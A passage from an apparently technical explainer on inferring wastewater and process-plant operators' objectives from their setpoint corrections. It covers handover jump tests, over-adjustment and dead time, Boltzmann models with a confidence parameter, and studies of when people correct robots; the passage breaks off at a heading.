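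The claim therefore does not hold for handover alone. Startups are themselves dangerous and could account for much of the 40%. The CSB cites guidance from an industry safety body that process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation. Yokogawa does not say how many of the company's incidents happened at a shift change, and one company's figure would not describe a whole industry.

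### Comparing the hours before and after

The handover studies described above measure conversations, log entries and what operators remember, but none compares setpoints before and after a shift change. Wilkinson and Lardner found little original research on handover since Lardner's 1992 field study, and concluded that industry needed to apply existing guidance more than it needed new studies. That may be right for safety, but it leaves open how far settings usually move when a new crew arrives. A plant could find out from its own records with a fairly simple test.

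For each handover, the analyst calculates

jump = average setpoint in the hour after − average setpoint in the hour before.

If crews differ only in personal style, and each moves promptly to its usual value, the setting should jump at handover by the incoming crew's offset minus the outgoing crew's. In the running example, crew A's offset is +0.2 mg/L and crew C's is −0.3 mg/L, so a handover from A to C should produce a jump of −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5 mg/L, and one from C to A a jump of +0.5 mg/L. A routine tied to the clock should produce the same jump whichever crew arrives. A lasting plant condition should produce no jump if both crews know about it and respond to it the same way.

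| Explanation | A hands over to C (mg/L) | C hands over to A (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal style accounts for the whole gap | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| A routine adds 0.1 at every handover | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| A lasting condition explains the settings | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Style accounts for 0.2 of the gap and settling for the rest | −0.2 | +0.2 |

The last row uses the gap of 0.2 between A and C that remained after adjusting for the plant's old settling tests. The jump test should give the same result without those tests, since sludge that settles badly at 18:30 will almost certainly still do so at 19:30. Comparing the crews at each handover keeps conditions nearly the same, including those that nobody measured.

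Style and routine can also occur together. Suppose the average jump is −0.1 from A to C and +0.3 from C to A. The routine is half the sum of these figures, (−0.1 + 0.3)/2 = +0.1, and the style gap is half the difference, (0.3 − (−0.1))/2 = 0.2.

If each crew's settings vary independently from shift to shift with a standard deviation of 0.3, the jump at a single handover has a standard deviation of about 0.42. With ten handovers in each direction, both estimates have a standard error of just under 0.1. The style gap would be barely significant, and the routine could easily be due to chance. Each handover should count as one observation, however many readings the log holds for those two hours.

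In some rotas, A and C never hand over to each other. If A always hands over to B, B to C, C to D and D back to A, the expected style jumps are −0.1, −0.4, +0.3 and +0.2. They add up to zero, so the average jump over a complete cycle still estimates the routine. If A and C instead alternate on 12-hour shifts, with A always on days, A always hands over to C in the evening and C to A in the morning. A difference between morning and evening routines would then look like a difference in style. The test can separate the two only after the crews swap days and nights.

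The choice of hours also affects the result. The minutes when both crews are present are best left out, because either crew might have made a change. Adamson and colleagues noticed that incoming operators read earlier logs after the handover, so some changes may come too late for a one-hour window. A longer window would catch them but would give the plant more time to change. The outgoing crew may also tidy up its settings before leaving, which would make its last hour unusual. Running the same calculation in the middle of a shift shows how large a jump ordinary variation can produce.

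Events timed to the shift are the most serious problem. A plant may switch products, begin maintenance or receive laboratory results just as the day crew arrives. At a sewage works, the morning handover may coincide with the rise in flow as people get up. Advice from a controller can also coincide with a handover. The program at Agua Nueva recommends oxygen setpoints twice a day. If a plant issued such advice at 07:00 and 19:00, the crews' responses would look like a handover effect. These events can look like a routine because they occur whichever crew is on duty. An event that always falls to the same crew, such as the procedure that made the controller PC117 oscillate on Crew 3's shifts, can instead look like that crew's style.

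When crew C doesn't know why crew A raised a setpoint, C lowers it and A raises it again on returning. This can also look like a difference in style between the crews. However, these jumps should stop once the condition behind A's setting has ended, while jumps due to style should continue.

When settings don't jump at a shift change, the reason is harder to identify. The crews may share an objective or be responding to the same lasting condition, but they may also be too busy to change anything or have inherited an override that nobody remembers. To rule out a forgotten override, someone has to find the original entry and check whether its reason still applies.

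## When is an operator only reacting to random variation?

Readings scatter even when conditions are steady, because sensors are imperfect and the contents of a tank never mix perfectly. An operator who treats this scatter as a real deviation and moves a setpoint to correct it is *over-adjusting*. Even several such corrections in one shift do not show that the operator wants a different target, and they make the plant less steady.

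### Deming's funnel

The statistician W. Edwards Deming illustrated over-adjustment with a funnel. Someone aims the funnel at a target and drops marbles through it one at a time, and each misses by a random amount. *The Funnel Experiment* (Singer and Ben-Gal, 2007) describes the four rules Deming compared for adjusting the funnel. Under rule 1, the person never moves it. Under rule 2, the person moves it after every drop by the size of the miss, in the opposite direction. Rule 2 doubles the variance of the results compared with rule 1.

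To see why, suppose an operator takes one reading an hour. Let *s*(*t*) be the distance of the setting from its correct value and *e*(*t*) the random error, which has variance σ² and is independent from hour to hour. The deviation that the operator sees is

*y*(*t*) = *s*(*t*) + *e*(*t*).

Cancelling it moves the setting to *s*(*t*) − *y*(*t*) = −*e*(*t*). The old error is now built into the new setting, so from the second reading onwards

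*y*(*t*) = *e*(*t*) − *e*(*t* − 1).

The variances of independent errors add even when we subtract one error from the other, so the variance of *y* is σ² + σ² = 2σ². Its standard deviation is therefore about 41% larger than σ.

Successive adjustments are also negatively correlated. Each is −*y*(*t*) = *e*(*t* − 1) − *e*(*t*), and the next is *e*(*t*) − *e*(*t* + 1). They share the error *e*(*t*) with opposite signs, so their covariance is −σ². Dividing by the variance, 2σ², gives a correlation of −0.5. Adjustments further apart share no error, so their correlation is zero.

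### Over-adjustment and a steady preference

A steady preference produces a different pattern of corrections than a reaction to random variation does. In the invented plant, suppose one operator agrees with the controller's setpoint of 1.5 mg/L but changes it every hour to cancel the latest deviation, and each new setpoint stays in place until the next change. On another tank, a crew wants about 1.9 mg/L, and the controller resets the setpoint to 1.5 every hour.

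| Hour | Random error | Deviation the operator sees | Over-adjusting operator's correction | Correction from the crew that wants 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 2 | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| 4 | +0.1 | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| 5 | −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 6 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| 7 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| 8 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

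The over-adjusting operator's corrections average zero, with four up and four down. The other crew's corrections average +0.4 and all go up. *Autocorrelation*, the correlation between a series and the same series one step earlier, is −0.48 for the over-adjusting operator. The other crew's autocorrelation is zero because the calculation subtracts the mean, which removes any constant preference. Such a preference shows up in the mean and the signs of the corrections instead.

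Eight corrections are too few to rely on the autocorrelation alone. When the true autocorrelation is zero, the standard error of the estimate is roughly 1/√*n*, or about 0.35 for eight corrections and 0.16 for forty.

An analyst can also produce a correlation of −0.5 by accident. The crew that wants 1.9 enters setpoints such as 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.8, and preference models treat this scatter as random error in choosing. If the analyst measures each entry from the previous one, the changes average about zero and no longer show the preference. Over a long series, their autocorrelation approaches −0.5, as it does for changes in any setting that varies independently around a fixed level. It is therefore better to measure each correction from the value the controller had chosen, and to check whether the correction opposes the reading just before it. The over-adjusting operator's corrections always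 do, while the other crew's are unrelated to the random errors.

A controller that resets the setpoint can also make over-adjustment worse. Suppose, as in Deming's rule 3, the controller returns the setting to the correct value after every reading, and the operator then subtracts the full latest deviation. Part of that deviation came from the operator's previous correction, which the controller has already removed. The next deviation is *e*(*t* + 1) − *y*(*t*), so the swings tend to alternate and grow, and after eight readings the variance is 8σ². The corrections still tend to alternate in sign, so they should not look like a steady preference.

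Corrections that keep the same sign may come from habit, but they can also be a considered response to random variation. If oxygen readings scatter widely, a crew may hold the setpoint high to keep the lowest readings safe. In *How to Improve Setpoints in Industrial Processes*, McMillan repeats the standard argument that a plant with less variation can run closer to its limits. In his experience as a control engineer, however, operators keep larger margins than this variation requires, which he blames on measurement error, lack of process knowledge and favourite "sweet spots", among other causes. If a plant replaces a noisy sensor and the crew's correction falls from +0.4 to +0.1, most of the old correction was probably protection against the noise.

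### When the process drifts

Deming's result depends on errors being independent from one reading to the next. MacGregor (1990) replied in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment* that such independence is uncommon in the continuous process industries, where active control has worked well for decades. If a batch of raw material pushes a product off target, the next reading will probably be off target too, and an operator who does nothing will let the deviation continue.

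The right response depends on how much of a deviation persists. Let *d*(*t*) be the deviation that would occur without any adjustment, and suppose a share φ of it remains at the next reading on average:

*d*(*t*) = φ*d*(*t* − 1) + *e*(*t*).

An operator who cancels every deviation in full turns the output into *d*(*t*) − *d*(*t* − 1), whose variance is 2(1 − φ) times the variance without adjustment. The best rule cancels only the part that is likely to persist, φ*d*(*t*). This leaves only the new error, and the variance falls to 1 − φ² times the variance without adjustment.

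| Share that persists (φ) | Variance after full cancellation, relative to no adjustment | Lowest possible variance, relative to no adjustment | Correlation between successive adjustments under full cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.05 |

Cancelling a deviation in full does harm when less than half of it persists and helps when more than half does. At φ = 0.8, it is almost as good as the best rule. These figures assume that the operator measures accurately and that each adjustment takes full effect before the next reading. With measurement noise, the best adjustments would be smaller.

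*Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control* (Kramer and Box, 1992) says that the cost of adjusting matters too. In an example from Box, Jenkins and MacGregor, each adjustment to a machine that makes parts has a cost. The best policy resembles a control chart, a plot with limits on either side of the target, and the operator adjusts the machine only when a measurement crosses a limit. A crew that ignores small deviations and corrects large ones may be weighing the same costs.

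### What happened in real plants

The most detailed measurements come from a plant where adjustment helped. *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues, 1992) describes a General Electric process that made a polymer in batches. Operators measured each batch's viscosity and could change the amount of catalyst in later batches. The process drifted, partly because some material stayed in the reactor between batches and the plant reused solvents.

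Over 106 batches in 1988, skilled operators kept the typical deviation from target (the root mean squared error) to 4.15 units. Vander Wiel and colleagues calculated that the deviation would have been 6.00 with a fixed amount of catalyst and 2.96 under their best rule. The operators had removed about 30% of the deviation, and the rule could have removed nearly 30% of what was left. Several months after the plant adopted the rule, the measured deviation was 3.48 over 213 batches, compared with a calculated 8.62 with no adjustment.

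The rule set the next batch's catalyst in gallons, measured from the normal amount, as

0.8 × last catalyst deviation − 0.4 × last viscosity deviation.

At the estimated effect of 1.5 viscosity units per gallon, this immediately corrects about 60% of a new deviation. Under the plant's rule of thumb, the effect was 0.75 units per gallon. If 1.5 is right, an operator who used the rule of thumb to correct a shortfall of 3 units would add 4 gallons, raising the viscosity by 6 units and leaving it 3 units too high. Repeating the mistake would produce alternating corrections even without random error. Vander Wiel and colleagues warned that the rule of thumb would lead to over-adjustment, although they did not measure harm from it.

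The plant had also used a control chart to decide when to change the catalyst, and operators sometimes overrode it, either when production switched to a grade with a different target viscosity or when the laboratory reported a very extreme reading. The extreme reading may be an error. A grade change is a real change of target, which the production schedule can confirm, and the new settings should last until the next switch.

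Evidence that operators make a working plant worse is mostly anecdotal. SPC for Excel's *Variation and the Funnel Experiment* describes operators who increased the variation in resin moisture by changing a dryer's temperature after each hourly reading. According to *Exponentially weighted moving average and industrial applications to feedback adjustment and control* (2001), managers at a Western Electric plant approached the physicist Walter Shewhart because they knew that adjustments often made matters worse, and he responded with the control chart. McMillan, in *How Do You Handle Manual Operations in Industrial Process Control?*, calls operator actions the fastest and most abrupt disturbances, but this is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement.

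Measured cases may be scarce because few people look for them. Little research uses plant data to study operators' actions, and Amazu and colleagues suggest this may be because of how and why plants record it. A plant could check whether corrections helped by subtracting the estimated effect of each one from the readings, as Vander Wiel and colleagues did. If the calculated readings vary less than the real ones, the corrections probably did harm. This check is reliable only if the estimated effects are accurate.

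Corrections can help without reflecting a new objective. The polymer operators changed the amount of catalyst constantly, and their judgement was mostly sound, but they were aiming for the same viscosity throughout. A learner that treated each new amount as a preference would have inferred the wrong objective.

### Correcting the same deviation twice

Operators can also overreact to a real deviation because of *dead time*, the delay before a change has any visible effect. Vegas, in *Add Control Loops to Eliminate Manual Actions and Sequences*, argues from experience that people are bad at anticipating such delays, lose patience and overreact.

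Suppose the oxygen in a tank falls 0.4 mg/L below the level an operator wants and would stay there without a correction. After each hourly reading, the operator makes a correction sized to cancel the deviation shown, but each correction only begins to affect the readings two hours later.

| Hour | Reading, relative to the desired level (mg/L) | Correction (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
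| 2 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 0.0 | none |
| 4 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 5 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 6 | 0.0 | none |
| 7 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

The correction in hour 1 was enough, but it hadn't taken effect by hour 2, so the operator made it again. The cycle then repeats indefinitely. A learner trained on only the first two hours would estimate that the operator wanted 0.8 mg/L more, twice the true amount.

Dead time also changes the autocorrelation. Over many cycles in this example, the correlation is +0.5 between successive corrections, −0.5 between those two hours apart and −1 between those three hours apart, so the reversal shows only at longer gaps. An analyst therefore needs to know roughly how long the plant takes to respond and look for reversals over that period. Where the response takes days, different crews may make the two corrections and a third crew may reverse them. This can look like a disagreement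 between crews, although they all want the same thing.

Automatic controllers are subject to the same delay. McMillan explains in *What Are the Biggest Mistakes You Have Seen* that the smallest achievable peak error after a disturbance is proportional to the delay (dead time), and the smallest accumulated error is proportional to its square. A delay in the controls themselves may therefore give operators more deviations to react to.

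### Moving a setpoint to hurry the controller

Sometimes an operator enters a setpoint without wanting the plant to reach it. *Troubleshooting Process Control Problems* (2020), a guide from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes operators who change the setpoint of a level, pressure or temperature controller to speed up its response to a disturbance. Many controllers act partly in proportion to the gap between the setpoint and the measurement. If the oxygen is at 1.5 mg/L and the operator wants 1.9, entering 2.3 instead doubles the gap from 0.4 to 0.8, which doubles this part of the controller's response. The operator can then lower the setpoint to 1.9 as the oxygen approaches that level.

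The log will contain entries of 2.3 and 1.9, and a learner that averaged them would infer a preference for 2.1. The value that remains after the oxygen has settled is a better guide to the operator's preference. AIChE recommends looking for loops whose setpoints vary widely relative to the controller's range. It also recommends talking to operators from several shifts, because shifts can handle the same control problem differently. Wide variation alone does not prove that operators are hurrying the controller, because product changes would also cause it.

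Some corrections are experiments. Hill and colleagues found that operators at the Fermilab particle accelerator often make a small change, watch the result and continue in the same direction if it helps. If it makes things worse, they go back to diagnosing the problem. Plant operators who work this way would leave a series of settings in the log but would have chosen to keep only the last.

The control software can also change a setpoint by itself. Under *setpoint tracking*, which AIChE describes as the usual configuration, the setpoint follows the measured value while a controller is in manual. This prevents a sudden jump when the operator returns it to automatic. But if the oxygen reads 1.7 at that moment, the controller will hold 1.7 until someone enters another value. Repeated switching without re-entering the setpoint would resemble Deming's rule 4, which moves the funnel over the spot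 where the last marble landed, so the results wander further and further from the target. An analyst can spot these changes because the new setpoint equals the measured value at the moment of the switch.

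## How does a model infer an objective from imperfect corrections?

Corrections vary even when operators' aims stay the same, so a learner cannot require every correction to fit an objective exactly. Many learners use a *Boltzmann model*, in which the probability that a person chooses an option rises exponentially with how well it meets the assumed objective. The *confidence parameter*, β, measures how closely choices follow that objective. The experiments described below involved simulated mazes, walking people and language models, but no plant operators.

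### The formula

The model gives the probability that an operator chooses option *a* as

P(*a* | θ, β) = exp(−β × *C*(*a*, θ)) / Σ exp(−β × *C*(*a*′, θ)).

Here θ is the objective, and *C*(*a*, θ) is the cost of option *a* under that objective, including its later consequences. The sum covers every option *a*′ available to the operator, including leaving the setting alone, so that the probabilities add up to one.

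When β = 0, every option is equally likely, regardless of cost. As β → ∞, the operator almost always picks the lowest-cost option. In between, each extra unit of cost divides an option's probability by *e*^β, which is about 7.4 for β = 2 and 1.2 for β = 0.2.

The learner begins with a probability for each objective and updates it after each correction by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | *a*, β) ∝ P(*a* | θ, β) × P(θ).

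An objective gains probability if it made the observed correction likely, and loses probability if it did not.

### From economics to machine learning

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces the formula to the economist Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on how people choose between a few options. In this theory, a person always takes the best option, but an observer cannot see everything the person considers, so the observer represents the unseen part as a random amount added to each option's value. If these amounts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities are exactly the Boltzmann probabilities, and β is one divided by the distribution's scale. In 1987, Rust extended the theory to sequences of decisions with delayed effects.

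*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers an objective from behaviour. Machine-learning researchers began working on it around 2000. Control engineers had studied essentially the same problem since 1964, as Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Many of the machine-learning methods use the same formula but treat the randomness as part of the person's behaviour.

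If the randomness comes from the operator, scattered corrections are a sign of inconsistency. In the economists' interpretation, the operator may be choosing perfectly well using information missing from the log, such as a reading from a hand-held meter. Both interpretations use the same formula, so fitting it cannot show which is right.

### One correction

Suppose an operator in the invented plant can raise, leave or lower the oxygen setpoint, and the learner compares two objectives, one where only ammonia margin matters and one where only energy matters.

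| Option | Cost if ammonia margin matters | Cost if energy matters | Probability if ammonia margin matters, β = 2 | Probability if energy matters, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | 0 | 2 | 86.7% | 1.6% |
| Leave | 1 | 1 | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Lower | 2 | 0 | 1.6% | 86.7% |

If the learner starts with even odds and sees one "raise", the odds become 86.7 to 1.6, or about 55 to 1 in favour of ammonia. With β = 0.2, the two probabilities for "raise" are 40.2% and 26.9%, so the odds are only about 1.5 to 1. The odds differ because the learner assumed a different level of operator reliability, although the operator did the same thing in both cases.

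The answer also depends on which options the learner assumes the operator considered. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a correction as a choice between the original behaviour and the corrected behaviour. If the choice here were only between "raise" and "leave", one "raise" with β = 2 would favour ammonia by about 7 to 1 instead of 55 to 1. The ratio would be lower because an operator who wanted to save energy could no longer lower the setpoint, so a "raise" from them would be less surprising.

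Larian and colleagues also show that as β → ∞, each correction becomes a strict rule that the corrected behaviour must be at least as good as the original under the objective. A single mistaken correction can then permanently rule out the true objective.

### Ten corrections

Now suppose the operator raises the setpoint six times and lowers it four times, in conditions that look identical to the learner. Each "raise" multiplies the odds for ammonia by *e*^(2β), and each "lower" divides them by the same amount. Overall,

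odds = *e*^(2β × (6 − 4)) = *e*^(4β).

With β fixed at 2, the odds are about 3,000 to 1 in favour of ammonia. Those odds are far too high, since ten tosses of a fair coin split six to four or more unevenly about three-quarters of the time. The assumed β is wrong. At β = 2, an operator who cared about ammonia would lower the setpoint 1.6% of the time, but this operator lowered it 40% of the time.

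The learner can estimate β from the same ten decisions. Under the ammonia objective, their total cost is 6 × 0 + 4 × 2 = 8, or 0.8 per decision. The best-fitting β is about 0.3, the value at which the model's expected cost per decision is also 0.8. The odds for ammonia are then about 3.3 to 1. Under the ammonia objective, the ten decisions are about 850 times as probable with β = 0.3 as with β = 2.

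Even 3.3 to 1 overstates the support for the ammonia objective, because the calculation uses the β that best fits that objective for both. Under the energy objective, the best-fitting β is zero, which means random choice, because the operator chose the higher-energy option more often than the lower-energy one. If each objective has its own best β, the odds fall to about 1.35 to 1, so a steady preference for ammonia margin explains the ten decisions only slightly better than random choice does.

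A more careful learner keeps a probability for every combination of θ and β, and updates them all together:

P(θ, β | data) ∝ P(data | θ, β) × P(θ, β).

Suppose it considers four values of β and begins with all eight combinations equally likely. After the ten decisions, it has these probabilities:

| β | Ammonia margin matters | Energy matters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.3 | 33.2% | 10.0% |
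| 1 | 8.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.04% | less than 0.01% |
| Total | 70% | 30% |

The odds for ammonia are now about 2.4 to 1. They are lower than 3.3 to 1 because the learner gives some weight to the possibility that β is only 0.1, in which case the corrections carry little information. A different list of β values would change the odds somewhat because there are so few decisions.

As in the earlier tests, each decision should count only once, however long the setpoint stands.

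### Why weights need a fixed length

β always multiplies the cost in the formula, so an operator's choices can reveal only the product of the two. In the running example, weights of *w*₁ = 0.6 on energy use and *w*₂ = 0.8 on ammonia margin with β = 2 give exactly the same probabilities as weights of 3 and 4 with β = 0.4. The first set suggests a consistent operator with mild preferences and the second an erratic operator with strong ones, but no number of corrections could distinguish them. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in competitive games and warns that a wrong assumption about β distorts the scale of the inferred weights.

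The usual solution is to fix the size of the weights. If *w*₁² + *w*₂² must equal 1, only the first description remains, with β = 2. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) instead requires the weights to add up to 1, which gives the same operator weights of about 0.43 and 0.57 and a β of 2.8. Neither convention is more correct, but two values of β are comparable only if they use the same convention and the same units for energy and margin. In the ten-decision example, β could be estimated because the costs were already fixed at 0, 1 and 2.

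Fixing the size of the weights is not always enough. *The Missing Coefficients* also requires the choices to vary in what they trade off. Suppose that raising the setpoint always adds one unit of energy use and one unit of margin. The corrections then determine only β × (*w*₂ − *w*₁). Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 with β = 2 give 0.4, and so do weights of 0.3 and 0.7 with β = 1. To tell these cases apart, the learner needs corrections from conditions where the same extra energy adds a different amount of margin, such as days with a heavier pollution load.

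Another approach is to ask people to judge each option against two fixed reference levels, as well as to compare options. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that this determines the scale, which comparisons alone cannot do. Plant staff could say which of two setpoints they prefer, and also whether each one is acceptable and whether it is good.

### The cost of a wrong β

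It is usually safer to assume a β that is too low than one that is too high. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) explain why in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. If a person never makes a mistake, the true objective remains among those that fit best, whatever β the learner assumes. But if the person does make a mistake, its probability under the true objective is at most

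exp(−β × extra cost of the mistake).

In the running example, a mistaken "lower" by an operator who wants ammonia margin has an extra cost of 2. The upper limit on the probability of this mistake is 67% if the learner assumes β = 0.2, but only 1.8% if it assumes β = 2. A learner that assumes a high β therefore treats the mistake as strong evidence for the wrong objective.

A low β slows learning. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the learner with β = 2 needs two more raises than reductions, while the learner with β = 0.2 needs twelve. At a plant where operators rarely correct the controller, that could take weeks.

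Bajgar and colleagues tested how a wrong β affects their own method, which estimates a range of plausible objectives instead of a single best one. They simulated four kinds of demonstrator in small grid mazes, from random to optimal, and trained the learner on each kind with all four values of β. They repeated this 30 times with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. When demonstrations were few, the learner did best if it underestimated the demonstrator's consistency. Overall, a slight underestimate did less harm than an overestimate. Their method needs someone to supply β, and they leave estimating it to future work.

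Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by giving people a known objective and recording how closely their choices followed it. In a study of seven people steering through a grid maze with deliberately slippery controls, fitting β improved what the learner inferred from their steering, compared with the common default of β = 1. Fitting β made little difference when people chose the better of two routes, because they did that almost perfectly. Moving a setpoint and switching to manual may likewise need separate values of β.

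A plant could try the same thing on a training simulator by telling operators to put energy first and counting how often they do, but the resulting β might be too high for a busy night in the real control room. Ghosal and colleagues also found that a fitted β did no better than the default when they simulated people who were consistently too optimistic about what would happen next.

### Letting β change over time

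Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used β as a running measure of how much a robot should rely on its model of a person. Their robot was a small quadcopter that shared a room with someone walking, and its model assumed that the person would walk straight to a known destination. At each step, the robot updated the probabilities of about ten values of β, giving older evidence less weight. If the person stepped around a coffee spill that the robot had not detected, β fell and the robot allowed for a wider range of movements.

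The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared a running estimate of β with β fixed at 0.05 and at 10. In the coffee spill case, the quadcopter almost always kept a safe distance with the running estimate, but got closer to the person with either fixed value. It also reached its goal sooner with the running estimate. When the person walked to a destination missing from the model, the quadcopter kept a similar distance under all three methods, but reached its goal several seconds sooner with the running estimate.

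A plant controller could use β in the same way, changing its objective less when recent corrections fit poorly. A fall in β may also suggest that the learner lacks a feature. But the motion-capture system in the walking experiment measured the person's position about 235 times a second. If a crew makes only a few corrections per shift, the estimate of β will respond much more slowly, and the conditions that lowered it may have passed by the time it changes.

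### A separate β for each judgement

β can also vary from one judgement to the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, did this for language models that learn from people's choices between two answers. For each choice, another language model estimated the probability *D* that the choice reflected a known bias, such as clinging to a first impression. They then set

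β = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k* × (*t* − *D*))),

where *t* is a threshold and *k* controls how sharply β falls around it. With *t* = 0.5 and *k* = 10, for instance, a judgement with *D* = 0.2 gets a β of about 0.95, and one with *D* = 0.8 gets about 0.05. In the oxygen example, a "raise" would favour ammonia by 6.7 to 1 in the first case and 1.1 to 1 in the second.

Horter and colleagues trained models on choices that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of their two sets of questions, the model with a varying β gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the original model and less than 2% for models trained with a fixed or random β. The improvement depended heavily on how well the judging model recognized each type of bias. It exceeded 80 percentage points for types the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, and was at most 1 point where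 the judge's accuracy was close to chance. The researchers simulated the biased choices instead of collecting them from people, so how well the method works with real human judgements remains uncertain.

In a plant, *D* could be the probability that the operator was reacting to a single stray reading. The learner should estimate it from something like the sensor record, and should not treat disagreement with the controller as a sign of error. If it did, it would give the least weight to the corrections most likely to show that the controller is wrong.

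*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) needs no judge because it makes β depend on the question and estimates β together with the objective. A plant could let β depend on the hour or the number of active alarms, but it would need enough corrections from each kind of shift to estimate the relationship.

### What a low β cannot explain

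The ten decisions gave a β of about 0.3, but the six raises and four reductions could have several explanations. One careless operator might have made them all. A careful operator might have raised the setpoint on the six days when the sludge was settling badly and lowered it on the other four. Or the log might combine six decisions by a crew that wants ammonia margin with four by a crew that wants to save energy. In the last two cases everyone would have acted consistently, and β would be low because the learner's description of the situation left out how the sludge was settling or which crew was on shift.

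None of the ten decisions was "leave", although at β = 0.3 the model predicts that an operator will leave the setpoint alone about 32% of the time. The chance of this happening is about 2%. A careless operator should sometimes have chosen this middle option, so its absence suggests two opposing aims or two different conditions, which the value of β alone would not have revealed.

Consistent errors can also mislead the learner. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person in a maze who heads for a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away to notice. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choices infers that the person does not value the larger reward much more than the small one. In a plant, an operator who thinks only about the next hour's electricity use might keep the oxygen low and cause a settling problem days later. These corrections could be so regular that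 the learner would estimate a high β and be confident in the wrong objective.

Operators may also fail to notice a difference that they would care about. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log of the odds of choosing one option over another as

η + β × (difference in value),

where η is a default tendency that has nothing to do with value. Suppose an operator raises the setpoint on half of the occasions when raising it would be better. The two options might be almost equally good, or β might be close to zero because the operator is not paying attention. The operator might also see a real advantage, but have an equally strong tendency to leave things alone. Xing proves that choices by themselves cannot separate these explanations.

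Response times may also help. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The fitted β varied sixfold between people, which is a reason to estimate it separately for each operator. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference in closeness was largest. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of that difference, but the time it took revealed something. Plant logs already record when operators make corrections. If they also recorded when the operator first opened the relevant screen, an analyst could try the same comparison, though a long delay might only mean that the operator was busy with something else.

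## What prompts people to correct a system, and how often are they right?

Researchers can judge whether a correction was right only if they know what the person was aiming for or what happened afterwards. Plant logs rarely include either. Some records from studies of robotics, sales forecasting and shop ordering do, although nobody in these studies was running a plant. In robot experiments the researchers set the task themselves, and a company can compare a sales forecast with actual sales.

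### Stalled progress

In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people experienced in remote robot control supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned to handle objects. Each person supervised three tasks and could take over at any time. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 time steps. For each task the researchers also trained a reference controller and used it to estimate the *value* of every situation. The sooner the reference controller could finish the task from a situation, the higher its value.

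One might expect people to take over when the robot does something bad. But by the reference's estimates, the robot's actions at those moments were about as good as its actions at other times. The difference was in its recent progress,

progress = value now − value *k* steps earlier.

For all eight people, the value had usually levelled off or fallen before a takeover. According to the description of the procedure, participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they had been told to do this, the finding is less surprising.

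Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simple model in which a person takes over with a high probability if progress is below a threshold and with a low probability otherwise. On held-out data, the model identified 60.6% of interventions, and 17.5% of the moments it flagged were actual interventions. The corresponding figures were 44.9% and 11.4% for a model based on the quality of the current action, and 8.4% on both measures for random guessing at the correct overall rate. Progress therefore predicted interventions better than action quality did, although more than four in five of the progress model's flags were false.

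The distinction would matter in the invented plant. Suppose ammonia in the aeration tank is too high on two nights, and the controller chooses the same oxygen setpoint on both.

| Time | Ammonia on the first night (mg/L) | Ammonia on the second night (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 21:00 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| 22:00 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 23:00 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 24:00 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The midnight readings are identical on both nights, but over the previous three hours ammonia has fallen by 1.2 mg/L on the first night and by only 0.1 mg/L on the second. A crew that responds to stalled progress would leave the setpoint alone on the first night and raise it on the second. A learner given only the midnight readings would classify the crew as inconsistent.

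A larger set of corrections also suggests that people respond to how a movement unfolds. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 3,585 corrections from 120 people who supervised a real robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. They trained a neural network to predict whether and when a person would first step in. The network received seven features of the arm's movement, including how directly the arm was heading for the hole and how easily an observer could guess its destination.

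This network predicted corrections better than the Boltzmann baseline, a network that received only a measure of path efficiency. Removing efficiency from the seven features made predictions worse when later corrections were included, so efficiency still mattered. Removing the distance to the hole generally made predictions better. The two networks differed only in their inputs, so the comparison shows that people attend to more than efficiency, but it does not test the exponential formula itself.

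### People are stricter with a good system

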